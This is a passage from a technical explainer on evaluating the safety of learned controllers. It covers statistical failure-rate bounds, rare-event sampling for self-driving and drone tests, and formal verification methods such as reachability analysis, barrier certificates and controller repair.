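Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from j = 0 to k

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j episodes fail. With k = 0, the formula reduces to the one for a clean record. A single failure in 299 episodes raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. The table gives the number of episodes needed at 95 per cent confidence:

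| Failure rate to rule out | Episodes with no failure | Episodes with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion |

He and colleagues mention a target of 1 failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects, and 1 in a billion flight hours for aircraft. A robot that handles an item every ten seconds would complete 30,000 items in about three and a half days, but an aircraft would need about 340,000 years to fly the corresponding 3 billion hours.

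Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, the estimated failure rate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. If testing produces no failures, both the estimate and its standard error are zero, so the interval contains only a failure rate of zero, as if the controller could never fail. GS and colleagues therefore reject this method and use Clopper-Pearson, which keeps its stated confidence for any number of episodes.

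They also calculate how many episodes it takes to show, at 90 per cent confidence, that a failure rate is below 5 per cent. It takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten and 2,275 with a hundred. They suggest saving effort by starting with a small test and adding episodes while a pass still seems possible. But each look at the results gives an unsafe controller another chance to pass. If the true failure rate is exactly 5 per cent, the chance of wrongly passing the controller is 9.9 per cent when the test stops at 45 episodes and 14.5 per cent when the evaluator looks again at 77. Evaluators should fix the number of episodes in advance or use a bound designed for repeated looks.

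### How many miles a car would need

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, apply the formula for a clean record to self-driving cars, with each mile as a trial. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their own rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

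without a single death. The table adds the figures for injuries and crashes, and for harder questions:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show a rate no higher, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
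| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, because the relative error at 95 per cent confidence is 1.96/√96, or 0.2. The test in the last row gives the cars an 80 per cent chance of passing if they really are 20 per cent safer. If they are only 5 per cent safer, the distance needed to show this from deaths rises to 215 billion miles.

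A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove by test driving that their cars are safe before selling them. Kalra (2016) calculates in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in six weeks. But a fleet of that size is already a large deployment, so the public would bear the risk while the developer collected the evidence. If the developer replaced the policy every month, about 15,000 cars would have to drive non-stop to collect 275 million miles on each version.

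The argument is much weaker for crashes, where 1.6 million miles without a failure would be enough. But a learned controller's crash rate may not predict its death rate. Human traffic has about 174 reported crashes for every death, and a learned controller could have fewer minor collisions and more severe ones. The human benchmark also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched human drivers then would have been much less safe than they were in 2013.

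### Ten thousand episodes per setting

Simulated episodes are far cheaper than miles on the road. GS and colleagues used them in October 2026 to decide whether a customer should accept a sealed policy. In their tests, an episode fails if the policy misses its goal or its total cost exceeds a budget of 100. Counting both kinds of failure keeps a policy from looking safe just because it ends episodes early.

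They trained policies for three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using four algorithms for each. SafetyAnt gives a four-legged robot a speed limit, while SafetyCar and SafetyPointGoal require a car and a simple point robot to reach goals among hazards. PPO and TRPO, which limits how far each update can change the policy, ignore the cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a penalty on the cost and adjust it during training to meet a cost limit of 25.

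Each policy ran for 10,000 episodes in every setting, and passed if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5 per cent. The table gives the results without noise, in per cent:

| Task | Algorithm | Task failed | Budget exceeded | Either | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt | PPO | 15.6 | 97.5 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 81.8 |
| | TRPO | 1.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
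| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| SafetyCar | PPO | 0.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 20.4 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1 | 3.7 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| | TRPO | 0.0 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 20.6 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| SafetyPointGoal | PPO | 0.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| | TRPO | 0.0 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 13.1 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

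Only two of the twelve policies passed. The TRPO policy on SafetyAnt failed the task in 1.5 per cent of episodes, so a customer who checked only task performance would have accepted it, but it exceeded the safety budget in 99.8 per cent of episodes. The PPO-Lagrangian policy on SafetyCar met the safety-budget requirement but missed its goal in one episode in ten.

The TRPO-Lagrangian policy on SafetyCar failed in 4.60 per cent of episodes, but GS and colleagues rejected it because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10 per cent. The true rate may still be below 5 per cent, but they could not show that it was. If the observed rate had stayed the same, about 16,000 episodes would have been enough for the policy to pass.

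The bound is also stricter than usual because it covers nine noise settings together. With 90 per cent confidence in each of nine separate claims, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 61 per cent if the errors are independent. GS and colleagues therefore apply the Bonferroni correction, dividing the allowed 10 per cent error by nine, which leaves about 1.1 per cent per setting. This is appropriate for a claim about the whole region. For the noise-free setting alone, the upper bound would have been about 4.9 per cent, low enough to pass.

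This close to the threshold, small differences reverse the verdict. The same policy passed when GS and colleagues added normally distributed noise to its actions, with bounds of 4.93 and 4.84 per cent at the two noise levels. It also passed in seven of the nine settings with delayed actions, although the study's text calls it unreliable under delays. The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points, so a difference of a few tenths of a point could be chance. A customer should not conclude from such results that noise makes the car safer, or use them to set the boundary of an operational design domain.

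The passes depend heavily on the budget of 100, which is four times the limit used in training. GS and colleagues report average upper bounds for TRPO-Lagrangian on SafetyAnt over nine settings with small perturbations. The average was 3.2 per cent with a budget of 100, 38 per cent with 50 and 80 per cent with 25. Ten thousand episodes can give a precise bound without showing that the budget is acceptable.

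Sensor noise at the 5 per cent level raised PPO's task failures on SafetyCar from 0 to 70 per cent, while the share of episodes over the safety budget fell from 19.5 to 14.6 per cent. On SafetyAnt, the same level of noise raised task failures to 86 per cent and reduced budget breaches from 97.5 per cent to zero. Reporting only budget breaches would make noisy sensors seem to improve safety. The combined failure rate reflects the worse performance on SafetyCar, where it rose from 19.5 to 74.5 per cent, but not on SafetyAnt, where it fell from 99.1 to 85.7 per cent. It also counts a missed goal and a safety violation equally, so an evaluator should report the two rates separately as well.

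GS and colleagues also tested "adversarial" noise, but those results are hard to believe. On SafetyCar, random noise of up to 5 per cent made PPO fail the task in 59 per cent of episodes, while adversarial sensor noise of up to 6 per cent caused no task failures. An attacker allowed larger errors should be able to do at least as much harm as random noise, so either the attack was weak or the two percentages refer to different scales. Passing the adversarial test is therefore poor evidence that a controller would withstand a real attacker.

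**A useless bound on the reward.** For the average reward, GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any quantity with known limits a and b:

true average ≥ measured average − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

On SafetyPointGoal, with a little noise on its actions, the PPO policy had a measured average reward of 26.45 and a guaranteed average of −273.54, a margin of 300. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1/9, the square root is 0.015, so the assumed range b − a must be 300/0.015 = 20,000. This range is far too wide, because the average rewards reported for that task are between 0 and about 27. With this range, reducing the margin to 1 would take about 900 million episodes.

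The same inequality works well for the cost, where the margin of 15 implies a range of 1,000. On SafetyCar, TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 28.9, with an upper bound of 43.9. To get a useful bound on the reward, an evaluator should first establish realistic limits on it, or cap each episode's reward and state the cap.

GS and colleagues trained only one policy per algorithm and task, all with the same random seed. Their bounds therefore apply only to those twelve networks and do not show that TRPO-Lagrangian is generally safer than PPO-Lagrangian, because another training run of the same algorithm could produce a better or worse policy. This limitation matters to a developer who is choosing an algorithm or plans to retrain, though not to a customer who receives a single fixed policy.

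### Estimating very rare failures

If failures are rare, estimating their rate takes many runs, even in simulation. Plain random sampling estimates the failure rate p as the number of failures divided by the number of runs, n. The relative standard error of this estimate is about 1/√(np), as *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) also notes. A relative standard error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about 10 million runs at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Estimating that rate to within 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence takes about 38 million runs.

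*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of Go2, a four-legged robot that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. At that rate, collecting 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs, and 50 trials on a real robot would have a 98 per cent chance of producing no failures.

**Importance sampling** makes dangerous scenarios more common in the test and then corrects for the change. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in operation and q(x) its probability in the test. Each failure counts with a weight of P(x)/q(x), which gives the estimate

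p ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over n test scenarios

The estimate is correct on average because scenario x appears in the test with probability q(x), which cancels the q(x) in the weight and leaves f(x)P(x), as in the definition of p.

Suppose a drone meets a strong crosswind on one flight in 1,000 and crashes on one in 100 of those flights, but never otherwise. Its failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If the evaluator adds a strong crosswind to half the test flights, each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 20,000 test flights, the evaluator can expect 10,000 with a strong crosswind and 100 crashes. The estimate is then 100 × 0.002/20,000, or 1 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 10 per cent. Plain sampling would need 500 times as many flights for the same relative error.

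The method can also mislead. Suppose a software fault makes the same drone crash on one calm flight in 100,000, which doubles its true failure rate. There is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 calm test flights will include such a crash. The evaluator would then report half the true rate, with a small calculated error and no sign that anything was wrong. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* warns that a learned test distribution has to cover the failures well, and that someone has to certify that it does. Evaluators commonly mix in some ordinary scenarios, as was done for Go2, so that no scenario has a probability of zero. This keeps the estimate correct on average, but a single test can still give a poor estimate, as in the drone example.

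When episodes are long, a few of them can also dominate the estimate. If the test changes the disturbance at every step, the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps. Over a hundred steps, weights of 1.1 multiply to about 14,000, and weights of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003. Testers therefore try to change only the steps that matter.

**Splitting** keeps the probabilities unchanged and divides the path to failure into stages. For a drone, the stages could be flying within 10, 5, 2 and 1 m of a tree, and then hitting it. The tester runs many episodes, keeps those that reach the first stage, restarts copies of them from that point with new random disturbances, and repeats this at each later stage. The failure rate is the product of the fractions of runs that pass each stage. If one in ten runs passes each of five stages, the rate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. In the ideal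 case, estimating this rate with a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 4,500 runs per stage, or 22,500 in total.

The simulator must be able to save an episode partway through and restart it from that point, and some randomness must remain after each restart, or all copies would behave alike. Splitting also needs failures that build up gradually. It helps little when a sensor suddenly fails while the drone is 20 m from the nearest tree.

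### Accelerated driving tests

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies importance sampling to traffic. The surrounding cars normally follow a model built from recorded human driving. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of these cars more likely to perform a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The weights P(x)/q(x) then correct for this increased probability.

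Training this network is difficult because almost all traffic is uneventful. In a related experiment on generating crashes, Feng and colleagues discarded the 99.3 per cent of time steps in which no crash could be imminent. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while an identical network trained on all the data made no progress.

Their basic test simulated 400 m of driving on a two-lane motorway. The table compares normal traffic with the trained traffic:

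| | Normal traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test, before weighting | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Tests needed for the same precision | 190 million | 91,000 |

The trained traffic caused about 20,000 times as many crashes per test as normal traffic, but reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of only about 2,100. Reaching the required precision takes 190 million normal tests, which contain about 30 crashes. The trained traffic would produce 30 crashes in about 9,300 tests, but the estimate needs about ten times as many tests to reach that precision because some crashes are weighted far more heavily than others.

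Feng and colleagues also found that when the network learned only from the traffic it was currently producing, it caused more and more crashes during training, but the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. A high number of crashes is therefore no evidence that a test covers all the important types. They avoided the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed policy, and the weighted crash rate then agreed with the rate from 234 million tests in normal traffic. For a much safer car, such a check would require too many tests to be practical.

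They also tested a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to simulated traffic. Across all their experiments, they report that the method reduced the amount of testing needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The weighted estimates are correct only for the traffic model, so errors in how it represents human drivers still affect them.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the traffic to the vehicle under test and estimates crash rates for three vehicle models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two guided sampling methods, adaptive stress testing and one based on diffusion models, found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where plain sampling found none. Estimating the failure rate is harder than finding failures because it also requires correct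 weights and good coverage.

### Guarantees from sampled scenarios

Some researchers build such bounds into the controller's design. They guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that the probability of a violation is at most ε. Such a controller is called "probably approximately" safe because the guarantee could be wrong (δ) and permits some violations even when it holds (ε).

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) alternates between training and testing. The program tests a candidate policy on random scenarios and, if it finds a violation, adds that scenario to the training. It stops when a test finds no violation and is long enough for the chosen ε and δ. With both set to 1 per cent, the formula for a clean record requires 459 scenarios. Because such a program may test many candidates before one passes, δ has to cover all the attempts together, as with the developer who submits 20 versions.

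Curcio and colleagues also tested published policies that others had trained with standard algorithms, and found that these generally failed to meet any safety guarantee. They describe their own policies as "formally verified" and state that a simulated humanoid robot never falls, whatever its starting state. This claim is stronger than their certificate, which allows falls with a probability of up to ε. Ruling out falls would require a mathematical proof covering all starting states.

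In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) try to find out where a policy is safe as well as how often. From sampled trajectories, they fit a barrier certificate, a function B(s) that is at least zero in states from which the policy behaves safely and negative elsewhere. They fit one certificate that allows few violations and another that allows more. A generative network then produces states that the two classify differently, and further training in these states reduces the difference between the certificates. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) has a similar aim for sets of starting states, and uses importance sampling to reach critical regions that ordinary operation would rarely visit.

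A boundary fitted to the samples will suit them better than new ones, so more samples are needed to support the same claim. For convex problems, a standard result is that (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d) samples are enough, where d is the number of adjustable parameters. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and ten parameters, this is about 2,600 samples, compared with 299 for testing a boundary fixed in advance. An evaluator can often avoid needing the extra samples by fitting the boundary on one set of episodes and testing it on another.

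### What every bound assumes

Simulated episodes are independent if each starts afresh with new random numbers, as GS and colleagues require. Hardware trials often share a battery, an operator or the weather, so they may not be independent. Suppose a team flies a drone 30 times a day for ten days without a failure. If the flights are independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent. If the weather decides whether all of a day's flights succeed or fail, the team effectively has ten trials, and the bound is 26 per cent.

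The trials must all test the same policy. The count therefore starts again whenever developers retrain the policy, and a policy that keeps learning in use never completes the required number of trials. Changes elsewhere in the control loop, such as a new camera or a worn actuator, can also restart the count. If a developer tests ten policies on the same episodes and keeps the best, its low failure rate is partly luck, so the chosen policy needs testing on fresh episodes.

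The hardest assumption to justify is that the trials sample the right distribution of scenarios. Prashant and Easwaran call it "trivial" to assume that trajectories sampled in training represent those in deployment, but in tests by GS and colleagues, the failure rate depended heavily on the scenarios. The PPO policy exceeded its safety budget in 19.5 per cent of episodes in the normal SafetyCar layouts, and in 91 per cent when the layouts had changes that GS and colleagues call mild. That is far above the upper bound of about 20 per cent calculated from 10,000 normal episodes. With the "hard" changes the rate was lower, at 68 per cent, so the evaluators misjudged which changes would be harder for the policy.

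An inaccurate simulator also breaks this assumption, as does an attacker, who chooses the worst scenario instead of drawing one at random. He and colleagues suggest evaluating such deliberate influences in the worst reasonable case, and using probabilities only for conditions that do not depend on the controller, such as the weather.

Evaluators can allow for limited differences between the test distribution and real operation. If no scenario is more than c times as common in operation as in the tests, the real failure rate is at most c times the tested one. For example, if snow makes up 1 per cent of the tests but 10 per cent of real journeys, and the tests are otherwise representative, an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate rises to 1 per cent. If the tests contain no snow, no value of c is large enough, and the bound does not apply anywhere it snows.

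## Proving safety by mathematical verification

In formal verification, the evaluator uses the plant's equations and the network's weights to try to prove that no trajectory from a whole region of starting states breaks the requirement. Testing covers only one starting state and one sequence of disturbances per episode, so even 10,000 episodes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000.

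### Reachability analysis

The most direct proof computes the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can enter from the starting region, and checks that it contains no unsafe state. An exact answer is often out of reach. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, point out that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches. No algorithm can give the right answer in every such case. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set that is certain to contain the reachable set:

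1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box.
2. Bound the commands that the network could give for any state in the shape.
3. Advance the plant model by one control step for all these states and commands, and enclose the result in a new shape.
4. Check whether the new shape, or any state the plant could pass through on the way to it, overlaps the unsafe set.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the end of the period that the proof has to cover.

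If the shapes enclosing the reachable states never overlap the unsafe set, the model is safe for the period analysed. If a new shape lies entirely inside the previous one, the closed loop can never leave that previous shape, and the proof holds for unlimited time. An overlap does not prove that the model is unsafe, because the over-approximation may have added unsafe states that the model cannot reach. Tools usually look for a real trajectory that violates the requirement, and report "unknown" if they find neither a violation nor a proof.

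Suppose the plant is x′ = x + u, the controller is u = −0.5x, and x starts between 1 and 2. From the first step onwards, x must not exceed 1.2. The closed loop is x′ = 0.5x, so the exact range of x after one step is [0.5, 1] and the controller is safe. A tool that bounds x and u separately adds [1, 2] for x to [−1, −0.5] for u and gets [0, 1.5], which exceeds the limit. The value 1.5 comes from adding x = 2 to u = −0.5, but the controller only gives that command when x = 1. The tool cannot prove the controller safe because it ignores how the command depends on the state.

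The error grows with every step:

| Step | True set | Set from separate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.875] |

The true set halves in width at each step, while the computed set grows 50% wider. After ten steps, the true set is less than 0.001 wide and the computed set is about 58 wide. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools for neural-network controllers often had large errors of this kind.

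### Splitting and richer shapes

The simplest remedy is to split the starting set. If the tool divides [1, 2] into four equal pieces, the worst piece is [1.75, 2]. The controller's commands for that piece lie in [−1, −0.875], so the next state is at most 2 − 0.875 = 1.125, which is below the limit. Splitting works well in one dimension, but dividing the range of each of 12 state variables into four produces 4¹² boxes, or about 17 million.

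A better remedy is to use a shape that keeps the link between state and command, such as a zonotope. A zonotope describes a set by a centre and a list of directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. In the example, the starting set is x = 1.5 + 0.5β, with β between −1 and 1, and the command is u = −0.75 − 0.25β, with the same β. Adding the two gives x′ = 0.75 + 0.25β, which ranges over exactly [0.5, 1].

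This calculation is exact because the controller is linear. Neural networks also contain non-linear functions, most often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1, the tool can split the set at z = 0 and treat each half exactly, but this may double the number of sets at every such neuron. It can instead enclose the ReLU between two straight lines, here 0 and (z + 1)/2, but this adds some unreachable values. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that verifying a neural network is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which is an open question, no method can solve every case in polynomial time, so every tool has to trade precision against computing time.

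The shape of the sets made a large difference in an early application to reinforcement learning. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) trained a controller to brake a car before a stationary obstacle. The controller had hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons. A second network computed the car's acceleration from the braking force and the car's speed, which are closely linked. Intervals and ordinary polyhedra lost this link, so their sets became too large to be useful after two steps of 1/15 second each.

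Tran and colleagues used star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow any linear constraints on the coefficients. The exact version of their method took 831 seconds for 50 steps because the number of sets kept growing. An approximate version, which merged the sets into one box after each step, took 104 seconds and lost almost no precision.

They proved that if the car started 97 to 97.5 m from the obstacle at 25.2 to 25.5 m/s, it would always have enough time to avoid a collision by braking fully during the first 60 steps, or four seconds. In a simulated run from a similar start, however, the car took about 8.5 seconds to stop. The proof therefore shows that full braking would still prevent a collision after four seconds, but it does not show that the learned controller will stop the car.

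Tran and colleagues also searched for the highest starting speed at which the proof succeeds. It was 26 m/s at distances of 90 to 100 m but only 4 m/s at 10 to 20 m, although by their braking formula a car can stop from 15 m/s within 9 m. The search ended at the first speed for which the proof failed, so higher speeds may be dangerous or merely unproved.

### The ARCH-COMP contest

ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition that also compares falsifiers, has a category for proofs about neural-network controllers. Four tools took part in 2026. CORA uses a generalised form of zonotope, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with polynomial approximations of the plant. CROWN-Reach bounds the network's output between linear functions and splits the set of starting states. The fourth, immrax, mainly uses intervals and polytopes.

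The 12 benchmarks contain 23 separate cases. The table gives the best result that any tool achieved:

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | Verified |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 × 20 for two controllers, third not stated | All three verified |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 × 500 | Verified |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advice | Nine networks of 5 × 20 | 3 cases verified, 5 violated |
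| Single pendulum | 2 | Not stated | Verified |
| Double pendulum | 4 | Not stated | 1 verified, 1 violated |
| Aeroplane | 12 | Not stated | Violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | Verified |
| Four-rotor drone | 12 | 3 × 64 | Verified |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | Unknown |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 2 × 64 | Both controllers verified |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Not stated | Verified for a smaller starting set |

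The tools therefore proved 14 cases safe, found violations in seven and left two unresolved. Sasaki and colleagues list unresolved attempts as "unknown" and report no time-outs. Running times varied greatly. CORA verified the drone in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could verify the drone only after shrinking the starting range of each variable to a hundredth of its size.

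CORA's result for the pole on a cart is similarly restricted. It covers 40 per cent of the range of each of the four starting variables, and so less than 3 per cent (0.4⁴) of the starting region. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this benchmark is hard because it has frequent control steps, each of which adds some error.

In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft's permitted speed rises non-linearly with its distance from the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a proof to this requirement. The starting set probably also contributes, because at its nearest and fastest corner the spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s, just under the limit of 0.403 m/s. Over-approximating the speed by 2 per cent in the first moments is therefore enough to produce an apparent violation.

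A verification result can depend on details of the model, as it does for the single pendulum. In that benchmark, the controller computes a command every 0.05 seconds and holds it until the next one. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this system. immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously, and under that assumption the same network violates the requirement. For attitude control, the contest report lists a violation for immrax in its table but describes a successful proof in its text.

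These results provide less evidence about reinforcement learning than the number of benchmarks suggests, because Sasaki and colleagues describe only the docking and navigation controllers as products of reinforcement learning. Most of the others were trained to imitate conventional controllers or other examples of good behaviour. The calculations are the same however the weights were trained, but a policy trained only for reward may respond more abruptly to changes in its inputs and be harder to bound.

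*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's contest, which used the same benchmarks and hardware. A fifth tool, NNV, also took part that year but solved nothing the other four could not. Progress on these benchmarks has been slow, because the returning tools solved the same cases in both years. The main change was speed, as JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

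### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Reachability analysis follows the system step by step, and its errors accumulate. A certificate avoids this by turning a claim about whole trajectories into a condition on single steps. The evaluator needs to find a function of the state and check that it meets this condition at every state in a region.

A Lyapunov function proves stability. Write g(x) for the state that follows x in the closed loop, and x\* for the target state, where the system should come to rest. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the conditions for a function V:

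- V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region;
- V(g(x)) < V(x) at every state other than x\*.

V acts like a measure of energy that falls at every step. For the plant x′ = 0.5x, the function V(x) = x² works because V(0.5x) = 0.25x² is smaller than x² unless x is zero.

Stability does not rule out danger on the way to the target. A drone may settle perfectly at its destination after flying through a tree. For this kind of requirement, evaluators use a barrier certificate, a function B with three properties:

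- B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state;
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state;
- whenever B(x) ≥ 0, B(g(x)) ≥ 0 as well.

A barrier function B proves that a system stays safe for unlimited time if B is at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and the system can never move from a state where B is at least zero to one where it is negative. Suppose x starts between 1 and 2, every state with |x| above 2.5 is unsafe, and whenever |x| is at most 2.2, the next |x| is at most 1.1. The function B(x) = 2.2 − |x| is then at least 0.2 at the start, negative at every unsafe state, and positive after every step. This proof covers only the moments at which the controller acts, and a proof for a physical machine must also cover the time between them. Some designers also use barrier functions during operation to correct dangerous commands.

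For complex systems, nobody can write down a suitable function by hand, so researchers train a second neural network to represent V or B. A trained candidate proves nothing until a verifier has checked the conditions throughout the region. Li and colleagues do this with α,β-CROWN, a general program for bounding functions that contain neural networks. To check that V falls, it needs a lower bound above zero on

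F(x) = V(x) − V(g(x)).

The program bounds F from below with a linear function, whose minimum over a box is easy to compute. If that minimum is not positive, the program splits the box and tries again. A simpler example uses intervals instead of linear functions. Let V(x) = x² and F(x) = V(x) − V(0.5x), with x between 1 and 2. V(x) is at least 1 and V(0.5x) is at most 1, so F is at least 0, which does not prove that V falls. After a split at 1.5, the lower bound on F is 1 − 0.5625 = 0.4375 for the lower half and 2.25 − 1 = 1.25 for the upper half, so V falls everywhere in the range. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of such boxes at once.

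If the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, developers can add that state to the training data, retrain the candidate function and check it again. This process may never end, and a failed check does not show that the controller is dangerous, since a different function might have worked.

The numerical tolerance and the required rate of decrease can weaken a proof that a tool reports as "verified". The proof requires V to decrease at each step, but V(g(x)) equals V(x) at the target, so the verifier needs a small tolerance there. In one example, Li and colleagues check that V(g(x)) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. This forces V down towards 10⁻⁵ but not to zero, so it proves that the system comes very close to its target, but not that it settles there exactly. Without the factor of 0.9, the condition would allow V to rise slightly at every step.

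The evaluator also has to account for trajectories that could leave the region where the conditions hold. In the same example, this region is the square where both state variables are between −2 and 2. The proof no longer applies once a trajectory leaves the square, so the evaluator has to find a threshold c such that all states with V(x) ≤ c lie inside it. Trajectories that start in this smaller area cannot leave it, because V does not rise above c.

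### Probabilistic model checking

Some failures depend on chance, such as a brake that occasionally does not respond. A collision is then almost always possible, so the evaluator needs to know how likely it is. Probabilistic model checking calculates this probability. The method needs a finite number of states, so the evaluator first divides the continuous state space into cells and works out which cells the system can reach from each one under the policy, and with what probability.

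Suppose a vehicle's brake responds with a probability of 0.9 at each step, and the evaluator divides the approach to an obstacle into a far cell and a near cell. From the far cell, the vehicle stops if the brake responds and otherwise rolls into the near cell. From some states in the near cell, the vehicle can still avoid a collision if the brake responds, but from others it will collide even if the brake responds. The probability of a collision from the far cell is therefore between 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) and 10 per cent (0.1 × 1). The model checker uses the worst case, so the evaluator can guarantee only that the probability is no more than 10 per cent. Splitting the near cell into smaller cells would narrow the range.

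Bacci and Parker's 2020 algorithm, MOSAIC, applied this idea to deep reinforcement learning. It builds the cells step by step while following the policy, treats the result as a Markov decision process, and bounds the probability of failure over a limited number of steps. It also identifies regions of starting states where that probability is acceptably low. More recent work, which Kresse and colleagues cite, extends the approach to policies trained to give the same command throughout each cell.

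Unlike a bound from repeated trials, this result has no sampling error and covers every state in a cell. But the evaluator has to supply the fault probabilities. If the brake fails twice as often as assumed, the worst-case probability in the example doubles to 20 per cent.

### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

If a safety proof fails, the controller may or may not be dangerous. Retraining can remove the suspected fault, but it changes the policy everywhere and may introduce new faults. Kresse and colleagues propose ReachECO, a method that changes the controller only where the proof fails.

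The method works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and give one fixed command in each. Kresse and colleagues use a type of controller that reinforcement learning can train but runs as a digital circuit of lookup tables. Step 2 of the reachability analysis is then exact because the tool can look up the command for each cell.

ReachECO follows the reachable set forwards until part of it could enter the unsafe set. It then tries other commands for the cell in question. Often none of them helps, for instance because a car is already too close to brake. The program then goes back one step and looks for a command that keeps the car safe for two steps, then goes back another and looks for one that keeps it safe for three, and so on. Two repairs may need different commands in the same cell, so a constraint solver chooses one command per cell that satisfies all the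 repairs. The program then repeats the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the repair affects.

Kresse and colleagues prove that every controller the method certifies is safe in the model, and that the method always ends if the numbers of cells, commands and steps are finite, though it may end with "unknown". The method finds a repair if one exists among the commands it searches, the proof's approximations are precise enough to confirm it, and the solver has enough time.

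For adaptive cruise control, the method repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. It took 19 seconds on average, given only that a collision is unsafe and with full braking as the only alternative command. It changed about 13 per cent of the controller's commands, mostly near the boundary beyond which braking comes too late. The controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. A rival method, which trained the controllers further with guidance from signal temporal logic, made none of them safe in every test.

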